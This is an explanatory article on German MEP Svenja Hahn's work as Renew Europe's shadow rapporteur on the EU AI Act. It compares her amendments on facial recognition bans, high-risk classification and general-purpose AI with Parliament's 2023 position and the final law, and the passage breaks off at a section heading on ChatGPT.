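# Svenja Hahn's work on the EU AI Act as Renew Europe's shadow rapporteur

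## Who is Svenja Hahn, and what was her job on the AI Act?

Svenja Hahn is a German politician who has been a member of the European Parliament since 2019. She represents the Free Democratic Party (FDP), Germany's liberal party, and sits with Renew Europe, the Parliament's liberal and centrist group. From 2021 to 2023 she negotiated the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, as Renew's shadow rapporteur in the committee on the internal market and consumer protection (IMCO). A shadow rapporteur follows a bill for a political group and negotiates its wording with the rapporteur, who drafts Parliament's report and leads its negotiations on the bill.

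Hahn comes from Hamburg and has a master's degree in media studies. Before politics, she did public relations for the pen maker edding and worked in communications and journalism, according to *Svenja Hahn*, a profile by the Brussels think tank Bruegel. She came to AI policy through Parliament's Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA), where she was Renew's coordinator, the member who organises a group's work in a committee. AIDA started work in September 2020 and had no power to write law. Its task was to study AI's effect on the European economy, examine other countries' approaches and chart a way forward, according to *AIDA Adopts Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age* (Pingen, 2022). AIDA adopted its final report on 22 March 2022, when other committees were already working on the AI Act.

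Hahn became Renew's coordinator in IMCO in 2024, and in October of that year the Alliance of Liberals and Democrats for Europe, the European liberal party, elected her president, according to IPAC's *Svenja Hahn MEP*. Since 2025 she has also been a federal vice-president of the FDP. When Parliament took up a revision of the AI Act in 2026, she was again Renew's shadow rapporteur in IMCO, Agence Europe reported in *Major digital files this year have their rapporteurs in European Parliament*.

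### The bill and its route through Parliament

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and sorted the uses of AI by risk. It wanted to ban systems that manipulate people subliminally or exploit the vulnerability of children and disabled people in harmful ways, social scoring by public authorities, and live facial recognition by the police in public places, which had three exceptions. It classed many more uses as high-risk, and companies could sell systems for those uses only if the systems met requirements on matters such as data, documentation and human oversight. Some high-risk systems were safety components of products like machines or medical devices. The others came from Annex III, a list of sensitive areas that included education, hiring, credit scoring, welfare benefits and policing. The Commission also proposed transparency rules for chatbots,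 deepfakes and a few other systems, so that people would know what they were dealing with. Most AI fell into none of these groups and carried no new obligations. Fines could reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, a figure that Competition Policy International's *Europeans should benefit from AI rules, says lawmaker* also gives.

A bill like this becomes law only if Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, agree on one text. A single committee usually prepares Parliament's position, but IMCO and the committee on civil liberties, justice and home affairs (LIBE) jointly led the work on this one. IMCO's rapporteur was Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and LIBE's was Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian who belonged to Renew, like Hahn. Five other committees contributed opinions. The German Christian Democrat Axel Voss drafted the one from the committee on legal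 affairs (JURI).

Benifei and Tudorache wrote a draft report, a set of changes to the Commission's text on which the two of them could agree. The committees debated it on 11 May 2022, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as ‘high risk’*. Other members then tabled about 3,000 amendments of their own, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments*. The two committees discussed the amendments on 30 June 2022, in a meeting that ran from 14.03 to 15.02 according to the Swedish-language minutes, the European Parliament's *Protokoll från sammanträdet den 30 juni 2022* (2022). That was too short to work through them all. The rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs did that work afterwards, mostly in private talks where they tried to merge the competing texts into compromise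 amendments.

Those talks ran into the spring of 2023. The committees had planned to vote on 26 April, as Agence Europe reported in *AI Act, MEPs fine-tune their position ahead of a vote*, but voted on 11 May. The Council had been ready to negotiate since 6 December 2022. The full Parliament debated the report on 13 June 2023 and adopted its position the next day, which opened the trilogue, the closed talks in which Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle the final wording. They reached a deal in December 2023, and Parliament approved it on 13 March 2024. The law entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions take effect in stages (Council of the EU, 2026).

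The European Parliament's *Draft Voting List on the Draft Report* (2023), a 351-page document from 8 May 2023 that set out the order of the committee vote, shows most clearly what happened to individual amendments at this stage. Compromise amendment 6 covered Articles 1 and 2 of the bill and the related recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law). If the committees adopted it, well over a hundred amendments on the same passages would fall without a vote. So an amendment tabled in June 2022 was in practice a starting point for negotiation. Its success depended on how much of it the negotiators put into the compromise, which a voting record cannot show.

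### What a shadow rapporteur can decide

Hahn had little formal power as shadow rapporteur. She could table amendments, as any member could, take part in the compromise talks, and advise her group on how to vote. Shadow rapporteurs also belong to Parliament's negotiating team in trilogues. She could not write the draft report or decide which compromise went to the vote, and she had one vote in the committee, like every other member. Her influence came from the rapporteurs' need for a majority, preferably a broad one, which gave them reason to listen to a shadow rapporteur who could promise her group's votes or threaten to withhold them.

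The 2026 revision followed a similar process. The rapporteurs' first draft included only the points they could both agree on, Agence Europe reported in *MEPs present first amendments to text on revision of AI Act*, and the shadow rapporteurs then published their own amendments. Afterwards, the rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs held compromise talks.

Hahn's job existed because two committees, IMCO and LIBE, shared the lead on the AI Act. A group that holds the rapporteurship normally needs no shadow rapporteur, since its own member is already in charge. But Renew's rapporteur, Tudorache, came from LIBE, so the group also needed someone in IMCO. The Social Democrats' rapporteur, Benifei, came from IMCO, and his group colleague Petar Vitanov represented them in LIBE. At the meeting of 30 June 2022, Benifei and Hahn spoke for IMCO, and Tudorache and Vitanov spoke for LIBE.

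The public record clearly shows only this division by committee. Hahn and Tudorache may also have split the bill by subject, but neither the minutes nor Renew's press releases mention this. Their roles did differ, because Tudorache had to produce a text that he could defend together with a Social Democrat, while Hahn was freer to speak as a partisan. After the committee vote of May 2023, she summed up what Renew Europe (2023) called "the liberal victories".

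The roles of rapporteur and shadow rapporteur overlapped somewhat. Both rapporteurs tabled amendments to their own draft report, alongside colleagues from their groups. In the voting list, Benifei's name comes first on a long series of Social Democratic amendments, and Tudorache's appears on many of Hahn's.

### What she wanted before the amendments

In the spring of 2022, on the day AIDA adopted its report, Hahn set out aims for the AI Act that hardly anyone in Parliament would have opposed. She said in a release from Renew Europe (2022) that the Act must foster innovation, support start-ups and smaller companies, guarantee civil rights and protect consumers.

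She was more specific the next day, in an interview with Foo Yun Chee of Reuters. She asked for "a general positive approach towards artificial intelligence" and complained that some colleagues dwelt on restrictions and prohibitions. She thought the Commission's definition of AI and its categories of risk needed improvement, and she wanted to keep matters that belong in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, out of the bill. She also favoured bans on biometric surveillance and social scoring. Biometric Update's second-hand account, *EU lawmaker highlights law enforcement benefits of AI applications, face biometrics*, has a headline that reverses her position on biometric surveillance, and nothing she said to Reuters matches it.

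The fullest statement of her views is an interview of 13 April 2022 for eco's *The Parliamentary View* (2022). eco is the association of the German internet industry, so her audience had reason to welcome her remarks about red tape. She described a fight on two fronts, against conservatives with "surveillance fantasies", such as biometric monitoring in public spaces, and against a left that kept trying to regulate applications of AI down to the smallest detail. She called overregulation of harmless uses "the biggest killer of innovation" and wanted narrow framework laws, with little bureaucracy for start-ups and smaller firms. She also said that the AI Act should deal with what is specific to AI, and that members should stop using it to regulate things that other laws already cover, which helps explain her remark about the GDPR. She wanted democracies to set the technical standards for AI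 before authoritarian states did.

In the interviews, Hahn argued for lighter duties on companies and firmer limits on surveillance. She disagreed with much of the left about company duties and with the Commission about surveillance, since the Commission wanted to allow the police some use of live facial recognition.

### The 363 amendments

Parltrack's *363 Amendments of Svenja HAHN related to 2021/0106(COD)* is the most convenient list of what she tabled. Parltrack is an independent database built on Parliament's own records. The list covers a smaller round of amendments in the legal affairs committee, dated 24 March 2022, and the main round in IMCO and LIBE, dated 13 June 2022. Each round has its own numbering, but Parltrack sorts both into one sequence, so amendment 449, on research, is from legal affairs and amendment 450, on facial recognition, is from IMCO and LIBE. The list leaves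 out co-signatories, who are named in Parliament's documents.

In the legal affairs round, for instance, amendment 352 proposed a complete ban on police use of live biometric identification. The European Parliament (2022) lists its signatories as Karen Melchior of Denmark, Hahn, and Yana Toom of Estonia, in that order. All three were from Renew. Melchior and Toom also tabled a milder alternative, amendment 353, which kept some of the exceptions, but Hahn did not sign it.

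The draft voting list names the signatories of the amendments in the main round. Its pages on Articles 1 and 2 and most of the definitions in Article 3 show Hahn's name on 34 amendments, always with co-signatories. Her name comes first on 32 of them, and since the order is not alphabetical, first place probably marks the office that drafted the text. Nicola Beer, Moritz Körner and Jan-Christoph Oetjen, all fellow members of the FDP, and Vlad-Marius Botoş of Romania signed all 32. Others, such as Morten Løkkegaard of Denmark and Sandro Gozi, signed some of them. This mostly German group of liberals did not speak for all of Renew. The Dutch liberal Sophie in 't Veld and the Slovak Michal Šimečka tabled a series of their own on the same articles.

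Tudorache signed 21 of the 34, which is a lot for a rapporteur whose draft these amendments sought to change. The overlap is similar in the recitals. Parltrack lists 16 amendments by Hahn from the June round numbered between 311 and 483, and 12 of them also appear in its *Activities of Dragoş TUDORACHE related to 2021/0106(COD)*. His total for the whole bill is 361, almost the same as hers.

The four he did not sign concern the definition of AI, an exemption for research, general-purpose AI (systems that can serve many purposes) and the wording on manipulation, where he tabled his own version. He did not sign her amendment to the definition of AI in Article 3 either. It seems more likely that he disagreed with her about how widely the law should reach than that he held back because of his office. He and Benifei had already proposed a definition of AI in their draft report, but that report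 also changed the definitions of emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, and he still signed Hahn's alternatives to those.

Several of her amendments come in pairs that are identical or nearly so. Amendments 450 and 451 add the same sentence to the same recital, and 464 and 467 both delete recital 19. Amendments 374 and 375 differ only in how they exempt identity-verification systems. One requires verification to be the system's sole purpose, while the other requires prior consent. Judging by the voting list, two overlapping groups within Renew were apparently collecting signatures in parallel, and Hahn and Tudorache each signed the other's text. For example, amendments 1051 and 1052 both concern the definition of remote biometric identification. Tudorache heads the first, with mostly Romanian, Slovak and Benelux colleagues, and Hahn is further down the list. Hahn heads the second,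 followed by Tudorache and her usual FDP colleagues. Both amendments in such a pair count towards both members' totals.

The figure of 363 therefore overstates the number of separate ideas, and not only because of the pairs. One paragraph of Article 2 listed eight EU laws on the safety of aircraft, cars, ships and trains. Hahn and her co-signatories needed nine amendments to delete the list and rewrite its opening line, and Voss and two colleagues tabled identical deletions for all eight entries. Amendment 311 only adds a reference to an opinion of the European Central Bank. Members of four political groups, including Hahn, submitted identical text for the definition of a "user" of AI.

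## Which uses of AI did she want banned?

Article 5 of the AI Act lists the uses of AI that are illegal in the EU regardless of safeguards. In June 2022 Hahn signed amendments that would have made this list longer and stricter. The most important would have removed every exception from the ban on live facial recognition by the police. Others would have banned predicting who will commit a crime and scanning private messages, and rewritten the Commission's bans on social scoring and manipulation. Parliament adopted much of this in 2023, but not the ban on message scanning. The member states then got exceptions for the police restored, and Hahn publicly attacked the result.

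### Live facial recognition

The Commission wanted to ban the police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions. This technology compares the faces or other bodily data of passers-by with a database while they are still in front of the camera. The police could use it to search for specific victims of crime, such as missing children, to act against an imminent threat to someone's life or a terrorist attack, and to look for suspects of any of the 32 offences on the European arrest warrant list that carried a maximum sentence of at least three years in the country concerned.

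To use these exceptions, the police had to weigh the harm that might follow without the system against the consequences for the people it scanned, and limit each use in time and place. They needed prior authorisation from a judge or an independent administrative authority, although in urgent cases they could start without it and request it afterwards. Member states could choose whether to give their police these powers, and those that did had to pass a law allowing it.

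Hahn's amendments removed all of this. Her amendments between 1233 and 1274 deleted the exceptions, and those between 1348 and 1387 deleted the balancing test, the authorisation procedure and the member states' option to allow such use. Parltrack lists 22 amendments by her in these two ranges, but they form eleven pairs and amount to one proposal. Other amendments made the matching changes to the recitals. In the legal affairs committee, in March 2022, she had signed amendments to Article 5 that deleted the three exceptions but not the rules on their use.

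It is less clear whom her ban would have covered. Parltrack prints deleted and remaining words together, so its list does not show whether the amendments also removed the phrase "for the purpose of law enforcement". Removing it would have extended the ban beyond the police to shops, stadiums and other public authorities.

Hahn signed no amendment to Article 5 that would have banned "post" remote biometric identification, which makes the same comparison with recorded footage. Amendment 546, to a recital, and amendment 3059, to Annex III, kept it in the high-risk class and exempted systems that only check whether people are who they say they are. The police could therefore have searched recordings for a face under the rules for high-risk systems.

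This made the distinction between live and recorded images very important, but it was vague. Under the Commission's recital 8, "minor delays" could not be used to get around the rules for live systems, and identification counted as "post" only after a "significant delay", whose length the recital did not specify. Hahn's two amendments to the recital dealt with identity checks and did not change this wording.

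### Crime prediction, private messages, social scoring and manipulation

Amendment 1223 would have banned AI that estimates how likely a person is to offend or reoffend, or that predicts crimes from people's profiles, personality traits or past criminal behaviour. The Commission had only classed such systems as high-risk. Amendment 443 justified a ban on the grounds that these systems carry a particular risk of discrimination and violate human dignity and the presumption of innocence.

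The official version of Parliament's June 2023 position (European Parliament, 2024) contains a ban in nearly the same words, though this one also covers administrative offences and predictions about groups. The resemblance is weak evidence of Hahn's influence, because Benifei and Tudorache had already proposed a ban on predictive policing in their draft report of April 2022.

The member states wanted a much narrower ban. The German news site netzpolitik.org published their demands from the December 2023 trilogue in *Die Wunschliste der Mitgliedstaaten* ("The member states' wish list"). Their text would have barred the police from investigating someone solely because of an AI prediction, without a reasonable suspicion based on verifiable facts and without a meaningful human assessment. The final Act bans predictions about a person's criminality that rest solely on profiling or personality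 traits. It allows AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective facts. The ban Hahn signed did not include the word "solely", and adding it probably permits many systems that combine a profile with other evidence.

Her proposed ban on scanning messages was not adopted. Amendment 1286 would have banned AI for the "general monitoring, detection and interpretation of private content" in messaging services, along with any measure that would undermine end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message. A month earlier, the Commission had proposed a law that could oblige messaging services to search for images of child sexual abuse. The amendment would have conflicted with that proposal, probably on purpose.

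Its recital, amendment 515, went further than the article by calling for protection against "general or targeted surveillance" by public or private actors, which could be read to include the surveillance of a single suspect. The ban also fits poorly with Hahn's complaint that her colleagues were using the AI Act to regulate matters that belong in other laws, since a service can weaken encryption without any AI. Neither Parliament's version of Article 5 nor the final one contains such a ban.

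The Commission had proposed a ban on social scoring that would stop public authorities from rating people's trustworthiness by their behaviour or personality if the score led to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life. Amendment 1197 would have narrowed the ban slightly by changing "a certain period" of observation to "an extended period". Amendment 1220 would have widened it to cover rewards as well as penalties, so that authorities could not give people with good scores privileges in unrelated areas. Parliament adopted neither change but made a bigger one by extending the ban to companies, which the final Act also covers. Parltrack's text is run together, so it is unclear whether Hahn's group had asked for this too.

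Her position on manipulation was closer to the final law. The Commission's ban covered subliminal techniques used "in order to" distort someone's behaviour in a harmful way, which suggests that a regulator would have to prove intent. Amendment 1169 extended the ban to systems that merely have this effect, and Parliament's position and the final Act both do the same. The Commission also banned exploiting groups who are vulnerable because of age or disability. Amendment 1181 extended this protection to individuals and added personality and social or economic situation as causes of vulnerability. The final Act protects people who are vulnerable because of their social or economic situation but does not mention personality.

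Parliament also banned practices that Hahn's amendments to Article 5 had left out, such as building facial recognition databases from images scraped indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV. *EP's Amendments to the AI Act* (Pingen, 2023) also lists bans on systems that sort people by sensitive characteristics such as ethnicity or religion, and on emotion recognition in policing, border management, workplaces and schools. Hahn had wanted to treat emotion recognition as high-risk. Her amendment 3066 added it to Annex III, along with systems that analyse tone of voice or body language, where they have legal effects or affect people's rights. She was therefore stricter about live biometric identification than about most other uses of biometrics.

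### The dispute over police exceptions

Hahn explained her position on live identification at an event in Parliament. Greens/EFA's *Biometric mass surveillance in Europe* (2022) and Silicon Republic's *EU lawmakers are calling for a full ban on biometric surveillance* (2022) both date it to 8 November 2022. Ten members from four political groups hosted the event with campaigners from Reclaim Your Face, a coalition of 76 organisations. According to Greens/EFA, the hosts from Renew were Hahn and her Danish colleague Karen Melchior.

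*EU lawmakers and civil society call on Member States*, a press release by Patrick Breyer, the Pirate Party member who moderated the event, gives Hahn's remarks at length. She began by saying that nobody in the EU wanted to follow China, Iran and Russia, which use AI for repression and total surveillance. Yet European governments were using the same technologies for reasons they considered good, and she thought the line between the two uses was "very thin". She said some governments inside the EU were already working against democratic principles, and that democracy "cannot be taken for granted inside the EU".

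This argument is about who may one day hold power, so it applies even if facial recognition makes no mistakes. Birgit Sippel, a German Social Democrat, said at the same event that even an error-free system would be unacceptable. The argument also helps explain why a judge's approval was not enough for Hahn, since a government that is dismantling democracy may control the courts. But it applies equally to recordings, because a government can identify everyone at a demonstration the next morning. Hahn's amendments would have left that use to the rules for high-risk systems.

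Some other speakers wanted to ban more than she had proposed. Benifei pointed out that the Commission's ban left out recorded footage and private spaces, and promised to work for a complete ban. The campaigners also wanted to ban AI polygraphs, behavioural analysis and the sorting of people by emotion or gender. Sergey Lagodinsky, the Greens' shadow rapporteur in LIBE, said Renew agreed that mass surveillance should be banned but had not yet agreed to a "catalogue", apparently a longer list of banned practices.

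The case for exceptions rests on emergencies, such as a child's kidnapping or an imminent attack, in which doing without the technology causes immediate harm. The Commission argued that the public interest outweighs the risks in a few strictly defined situations. Judges, time limits and national laws were supposed to prevent abuse. In Parliament, the centre-right European People's Party was the main defender of this view. But the right was not united. Rob Rooken, the European Conservatives and Reformists' shadow rapporteur in LIBE, sat in the audience on 8 November and backed an ambitious ban.

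The member states wanted even broader exceptions than the Commission. Some wanted to let police use live identification against substantial threats to critical infrastructure, according to Biometric Update's *EU parliament majority now in favor of banning AI surveillance in public*, a summary of reporting by Politico in September 2022. France in particular regarded facial recognition as necessary for public safety. It was preparing for the 2024 Paris Olympics, and in May 2023 its constitutional court approved AI-powered video surveillance for the games, according to Investigate Europe's *France spearheads member state campaign*.

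Renew had been divided. Earlier in 2022, Tudorache said that the police had legitimate uses for facial recognition. In September he told Politico that "the mood has changed" and that most of his group supported a ban, because exceptions would be very hard to control. He seems to have changed his position before then, since in June he had signed amendments with Hahn that deleted the recital on the three exceptions.

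Hahn did not expect the ban to survive. She told the campaigners in November that the member states wanted these tools for what they called "good causes", and asked for help pressuring national governments. According to her, only Germany opposed the tools in the Council, because the coalition agreement of its government, which then included the FDP, required it to.

### What Parliament won and lost

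In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted the ban on live identification without exceptions. It deleted the same passages as Hahn's amendments, and also the words "for the purpose of law enforcement", so that the ban covered anyone who used such a system in a public place. Parliament also went further than Hahn on recordings, banning the analysis of recorded footage from public places unless a court had authorised it in advance and it was strictly necessary for a targeted search connected to a specific serious crime that had already taken place.

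The member states rejected most of this. By November 2023 Parliament's negotiators were considering accepting limited live identification by the police in return for concessions elsewhere, according to Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions*. In the December demands that netzpolitik.org published, the governments asked for three exceptions for live identification, with a shorter list of offences than the Commission's, a four-year sentence threshold and up to 48 hours to seek a judge's authorisation in urgent cases. They wanted no ban on analysing recordings, only the high-risk rules and a duty to notify the authorities. Tudorache apparently supported the governments' demands for a time, while Benifei resisted them.

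The final Act keeps exceptions for the same three purposes as the Commission's proposal but narrows them. The police may use live identification to search for missing people and for victims of kidnapping, human trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may use it against an imminent threat to life, or against a terrorist threat that is "genuine and present or genuine and foreseeable", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*. They may also use it to find or identify suspects of offences listed in an annex, if the maximum sentence is at least four years. In urgent cases they have 24 hours to request authorisation. The ban applies only to law enforcement, so it doesn't cover private companies.

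Supporters of the exceptions could fairly call this stricter than the Commission's original text, but Patrick Breyer argued that it was still far too wide. In *AI Act threatens to make facial surveillance commonplace in Europe*, he wrote that more than 6,000 people were wanted under European arrest warrants for the listed offences, and concluded that a government could justify permanent live surveillance of any public space. His conclusion assumes that judges would approve such searches everywhere and indefinitely, although the Act requires them to limit each one in time and place. With so many people wanted, however, the police will seldom lack a suspect to name in a request.

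The bans on other biometric practices also became narrower. The final Act forbids emotion recognition only in workplaces and education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. Reclaim Your Face objected in *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance* that the police could therefore still use AI to judge whether someone is lying, and could sort people in CCTV footage by skin colour. When Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, Vieth-Ditlmann and Aszódi (2024) acknowledged basic safeguards for fundamental rights in *EU Parliament votes on AI Act* but complained of "glaring loopholes".

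### The "attack on civil rights"

Hahn made her sharpest criticism in January 2024, about police searches of recorded footage. The deal of December 2023 had allowed these searches only for people convicted or suspected of a serious crime. Officials then turned the deal into legal text under the direction of Spain, which held the Council's presidency. According to Reclaim Your Face, the Spanish negotiators had promised that nothing of substance would change at this stage.

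A draft of 22 December contained changes of substance all the same. Bodoky (2024), in *EU*, describes three of them:

- The list of offences that could justify a search of recordings had disappeared, and a looser requirement of some connection to a criminal offence had taken its place.
- The police could obtain authorisation up to 48 hours after starting a search.
- They needed no authorisation for the first identification of a possible suspect, if they relied on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence.

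Hahn found it "unspeakable" that the text no longer matched the agreement on crucial points, Table.Media's *AI Act* (2024) reported on 12 January. She called the final text an "attack on civil rights" that could allow "irresponsible and disproportionate use of biometric identification technology" of a kind otherwise known only from authoritarian states, according to Biometric Update's *EU lawmaker*. She also told netzpolitik.org that footage might count as recorded after only a few minutes, which would make searching it hard to tell apart from live surveillance. She added that police could now use facial recognition to pursue even minor administrative offences.

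Her complaint about the procedure seems justified. Breyer and Reclaim Your Face also said that the limit to serious crimes had been dropped, and Breyer noted that the result fell short of what Parliament's press release had announced. Her point about delay identified a weakness in the final Act, which sets no minimum delay, although according to a recital the rules on recordings must not be used to get around the ban on live identification. The claim about administrative offences fits the text less well, because the text still required a connection to a criminal offence. Breyer's examples of trespassing and graffiti fit the wording better.

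The changes stayed in the law. On recordings, the final Act is closer than Parliament's position to the amendments Hahn signed in 2022, since the Act and those amendments both treat systems used on recordings as high-risk. Hahn protested the loss of the court approval and the limit to serious crimes. Both came from Parliament's 2023 position, not from her amendments to Article 5 or Annex III.

In February 2024, the Commission reminded governments that they may adopt stricter national rules on facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *EU reaches deal on technical details of AI Act*. heise online's *Data protection amendment* reported from a parliamentary hearing that year that Germany's coalition, which included Hahn's party, had agreed that it did not want to use the remaining loopholes. The coalition broke up in November 2024. Hahn and 16 other members of the European Parliament,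 most of them from Renew and the Greens, also signed a question to the Commission about which places count as "publicly accessible" and whether these include the areas around schools (Hojsík, Ódor and colleagues, 2024).

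## How did she want high-risk and general-purpose AI regulated?

Hahn wanted fewer AI systems to count as high-risk and lighter duties for those that did. Under the amendments she signed in June 2022, a company would have assessed for itself whether its system was likely to cause serious harm, and the Act's requirements would have applied only if the company decided that it was. For general-purpose AI, her amendments put most duties on whoever adapted a system to a particular use. Parliament's position of June 2023 also contained a risk test, but with a check by the authorities, and it gave the developers of large AI models many duties that her amendments had not included.

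### The risk test

The Commission's proposal classified a system as high-risk if its intended use appeared in Annex III, regardless of how it worked or how little harm it could do. According to Agence Europe, Benifei and Tudorache extended the list in their draft report.

Amendment 1437 made the list only a first filter. A system in one of the areas of Annex III would be high-risk only if an individual assessment showed that it was likely to cause "significant harm". Amendment 1456 described this assessment in a new Article 6a. The provider, usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, would carry it out and cover six points:

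- the possible harms to people's lives, health, safety or fundamental rights, or to society at large
- how likely and how severe these harms are
- the system's benefits for the people affected and for society
- the measures that could prevent or reduce the harms
- whether anyone could reverse the harms
- how far the system makes decisions without human influence

How strict the test was depended on two definitions in Parltrack's list. Amendment 939 defined risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Amendment 940 defined significant harm as material harm of "exceptional" severity to a person, an organisation or society. Severity was exceptional in particular if the harm was hardly reversible, if it materially damaged someone's health or safety, or if the affected person depended on the outcome.

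These definitions fit the test poorly. If risk combines probability and severity, a grave harm can matter even when it is unlikely. But the test in amendment 1437 was whether significant harm was likely, so a system with a small chance of causing a disaster could have escaped the rules. The amendment also did not specify whether harm had to be likely for each person or across everyone affected. If a tool rejects one applicant in a hundred because of their sex, any single applicant will probably be unharmed, but about 100 of 10,000 applicants will suffer discrimination.

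Tudorache signed the definition of significant harm but neither the test nor Article 6a, according to Parltrack (2022). His amendment 1435 contained a much narrower exemption, covering only systems that were not safety components, used no biometric or personal data, and played no part in decisions about people. Nicola Beer, Hahn's colleague from the FDP, signed both the test and Article 6a, according to her list in Parltrack (2022).

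### A hiring tool under four texts

Suppose a company sells software that ranks 500 applicants for a job, and a recruiter interviews the top 20. The Commission's proposal classifies this tool as high-risk because Annex III includes recruitment. Its provider must manage risks, check the training data, write technical documentation, and build in record-keeping and human oversight. The provider certifies its own compliance. Among the uses in Annex III, the Commission proposed outside assessment only for remote biometric identification.

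Under Hahn's amendments, this tool might or might not count as high-risk. Amendment 3108 covered tools that make hiring decisions on their own or "materially influence" them, which includes this one because 480 applicants never get an interview. The provider must then judge whether significant harm is likely. It could decide that it isn't, because rejected applicants can apply elsewhere and a human makes the final choice. But it could also decide that a biased ranking would cause significant harm, because it violates the right to equal treatment and the applicants depend on the result. If the provider decides that significant harm is unlikely, the high-risk requirements do not apply, and Article 6a does not oblige it to tell anyone.

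The European Parliament's position of June 2023 also made the tool high-risk only if it posed a "significant risk of harm" to health, safety or fundamental rights. But a provider that believed its tool posed no such risk had to notify the national supervisory authority and give its reasons, and the authority had three months to object. Providers that misclassified a system and put it on the market before that deadline faced fines.

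The final Act, adopted in 2024, treats systems in Annex III as high-risk unless they pose no significant risk because they only do a narrow procedural task, improve work a human has already finished, check earlier human decisions for patterns, or prepare for a later assessment. This exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Software that ranks job applicants almost certainly does so, since it uses personal data to evaluate them, and is therefore high-risk. Software that only converts CVs into a uniform format could be exempt, but its provider would have to document its reasons and register the system.

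In the legal affairs committee, Hahn's Renew colleagues Karen Melchior and Yana Toom proposed banning such tools altogether. Hahn did not sign their proposal, amendment 548. In the European Parliament's amendment document, they argued that AI repeats existing inequalities and pointed to recruitment systems that American companies had dropped after cases of discrimination, notably against women.

### Lighter requirements

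Systems that failed Hahn's test would still have faced softer rules than the Commission proposed. Article 6a asked their providers to meet the requirements only in a way that was "appropriate and proportionate to the identified risks". Other amendments weakened the requirements one by one:

| Requirement | Commission, 2021 | Amendment she signed | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
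| Foreseeable misuse | Provider must assess the risks | 1591: duty deleted | Duty kept | Duty kept |
| Reducing risks through design | As far as possible | 1621: as far as economically and technologically feasible | As far as technically feasible | As far as technically feasible |
| Data quality | Relevant, representative, free of errors and complete | 1715: best efforts, in line with industry standards | Vetted for errors and as complete as possible | Free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible" |
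| Human oversight | For every high-risk system | 1812: only where proportionate and where technical safeguards are not enough | In proportion to the risks | For every high-risk system, with measures that match the risks |
| Stopping the system | "Stop" button or similar procedure | 1841: only where reasonable and feasible, and not if intervening increases risks or harms performance | "Stop" function, with an exception for added risk or worse performance | "Stop" function without this exception |

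The change on misuse might have mattered most in practice. An employer could use the ranking tool to reject everyone below 20th place without looking at their applications, even if the instructions forbid it. Amendment 1591 removed the provider's duty to assess this risk, although the provider can easily foresee such misuse. Amendment 1587 also narrowed the analysis to the risks "most likely to occur" when the system was used for its intended purpose, and amendment 1801 deleted a duty to warn users about foreseeable misuse.

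Hahn's proposed wording on data and on stopping a system came closest to success. Amendment 1715, which Tudorache also signed, contains the phrase "to the best extent possible", as does the final Act. But the member states had also used the phrase in their position of December 2022, so it may have come from them. Parliament's exception to the "stop" function closely follows amendment 1841, but negotiators dropped it in the trilogue.

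Hahn's side had good arguments on both points. No large data set is entirely free of errors, so providers could not deliver what the Commission was asking for. Stopping a system can also be dangerous, for instance when it is balancing the load on a power grid. The general reason, given in amendment 613, was that the requirements should be effective "without adding undue regulatory burdens or costs on operators". The reason for the risk test was similar. Annex III covers whole areas of use, but some systems in those areas do little harm, and their providers may be able to judge this better than a legislator.

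The main objection to the test is that providers would have applied it to their own systems. They would have avoided costs by finding no significant harm, unless an authority later disagreed. Amendment 2848 would also have weakened the deterrent by limiting fines for breaking most of the Act's requirements to cases of gross negligence and halving the maximum fine to €10 million or 2% of turnover.

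Hahn's test would have let providers decide whether the requirements applied to them at all. This went further than the Commission's text, which let most providers certify only that they had met the requirements. Under her amendment 2772, anyone who thought that an AI system had violated their rights could have complained to a supervisory authority, which would have had six months to decide, but a rejected applicant would first have had to find out that software had ranked them.

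Parliament's notification procedure addressed much of this objection while keeping the idea that not every Annex III system should face the full rules. It would have created more work for the authorities, who would have had to review each claim within three months or let it stand provisionally.

### General-purpose AI before ChatGPT

The Commission's proposal did not mention general-purpose AI. Its high-risk rules depended on a system's intended purpose, but a system that can translate, answer questions and recognise images has no single purpose. The proposal therefore left unclear whether the duties fell on the developer of such a system or on a company that built a product with it.

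Hahn signed a first proposal on general-purpose AI, Amendment 498, in the legal affairs committee in March 2022. It would have added an Article 3a, under which a general-purpose application had no intended purpose until someone adapted it to a use that the Act covered. Whoever adapted it and put it on the market or into service would become the provider, with the provider's duties. The original developer would have to give the new provider the information it needed to comply, but would not have to compromise its own intellectual property or trade secrets. The developer would be responsible only for the accuracy of this information.

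If the company in the hiring example had built its tool on someone else's language model, it would have had to assess the tool and meet any high-risk requirements. The model's developer would only have had to give it information. This makes some sense, because a developer cannot foresee every use of its model, while the company knows what its own product does. But some faults come from the model itself, such as biases from its training data, and a small company may be unable to find or fix them.

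The version that Hahn signed in June 2022, amendment 1129, added a requirement for the developer to comply "at all times" with Article 15, which covered accuracy, robustness (coping with errors and unexpected inputs) and cybersecurity. The developer was responsible for this to the company that adapted its system. The new duty partly answered the objection about faults in the model, but it was hard to apply because Article 15 required a level of accuracy appropriate to a system's intended purpose, and under Article 3a general-purpose AI had no intended purpose.

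Amendment 1977 created another gap by stating that companies supplying software, including "general purpose application programming interfaces", were not providers. Developers often sell access to their models through such interfaces, which let other companies' software send requests to a model. They could therefore have argued that even the duties in Article 3a did not apply to them.

The member states were also undecided in 2022. An earlier Council draft had applied some of the high-risk requirements directly to general-purpose AI, but a later compromise text left it to the Commission to specify, after a detailed impact assessment, how they should apply. Hahn's amendments would have settled the question in the law itself.

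### What changed after ChatGPT

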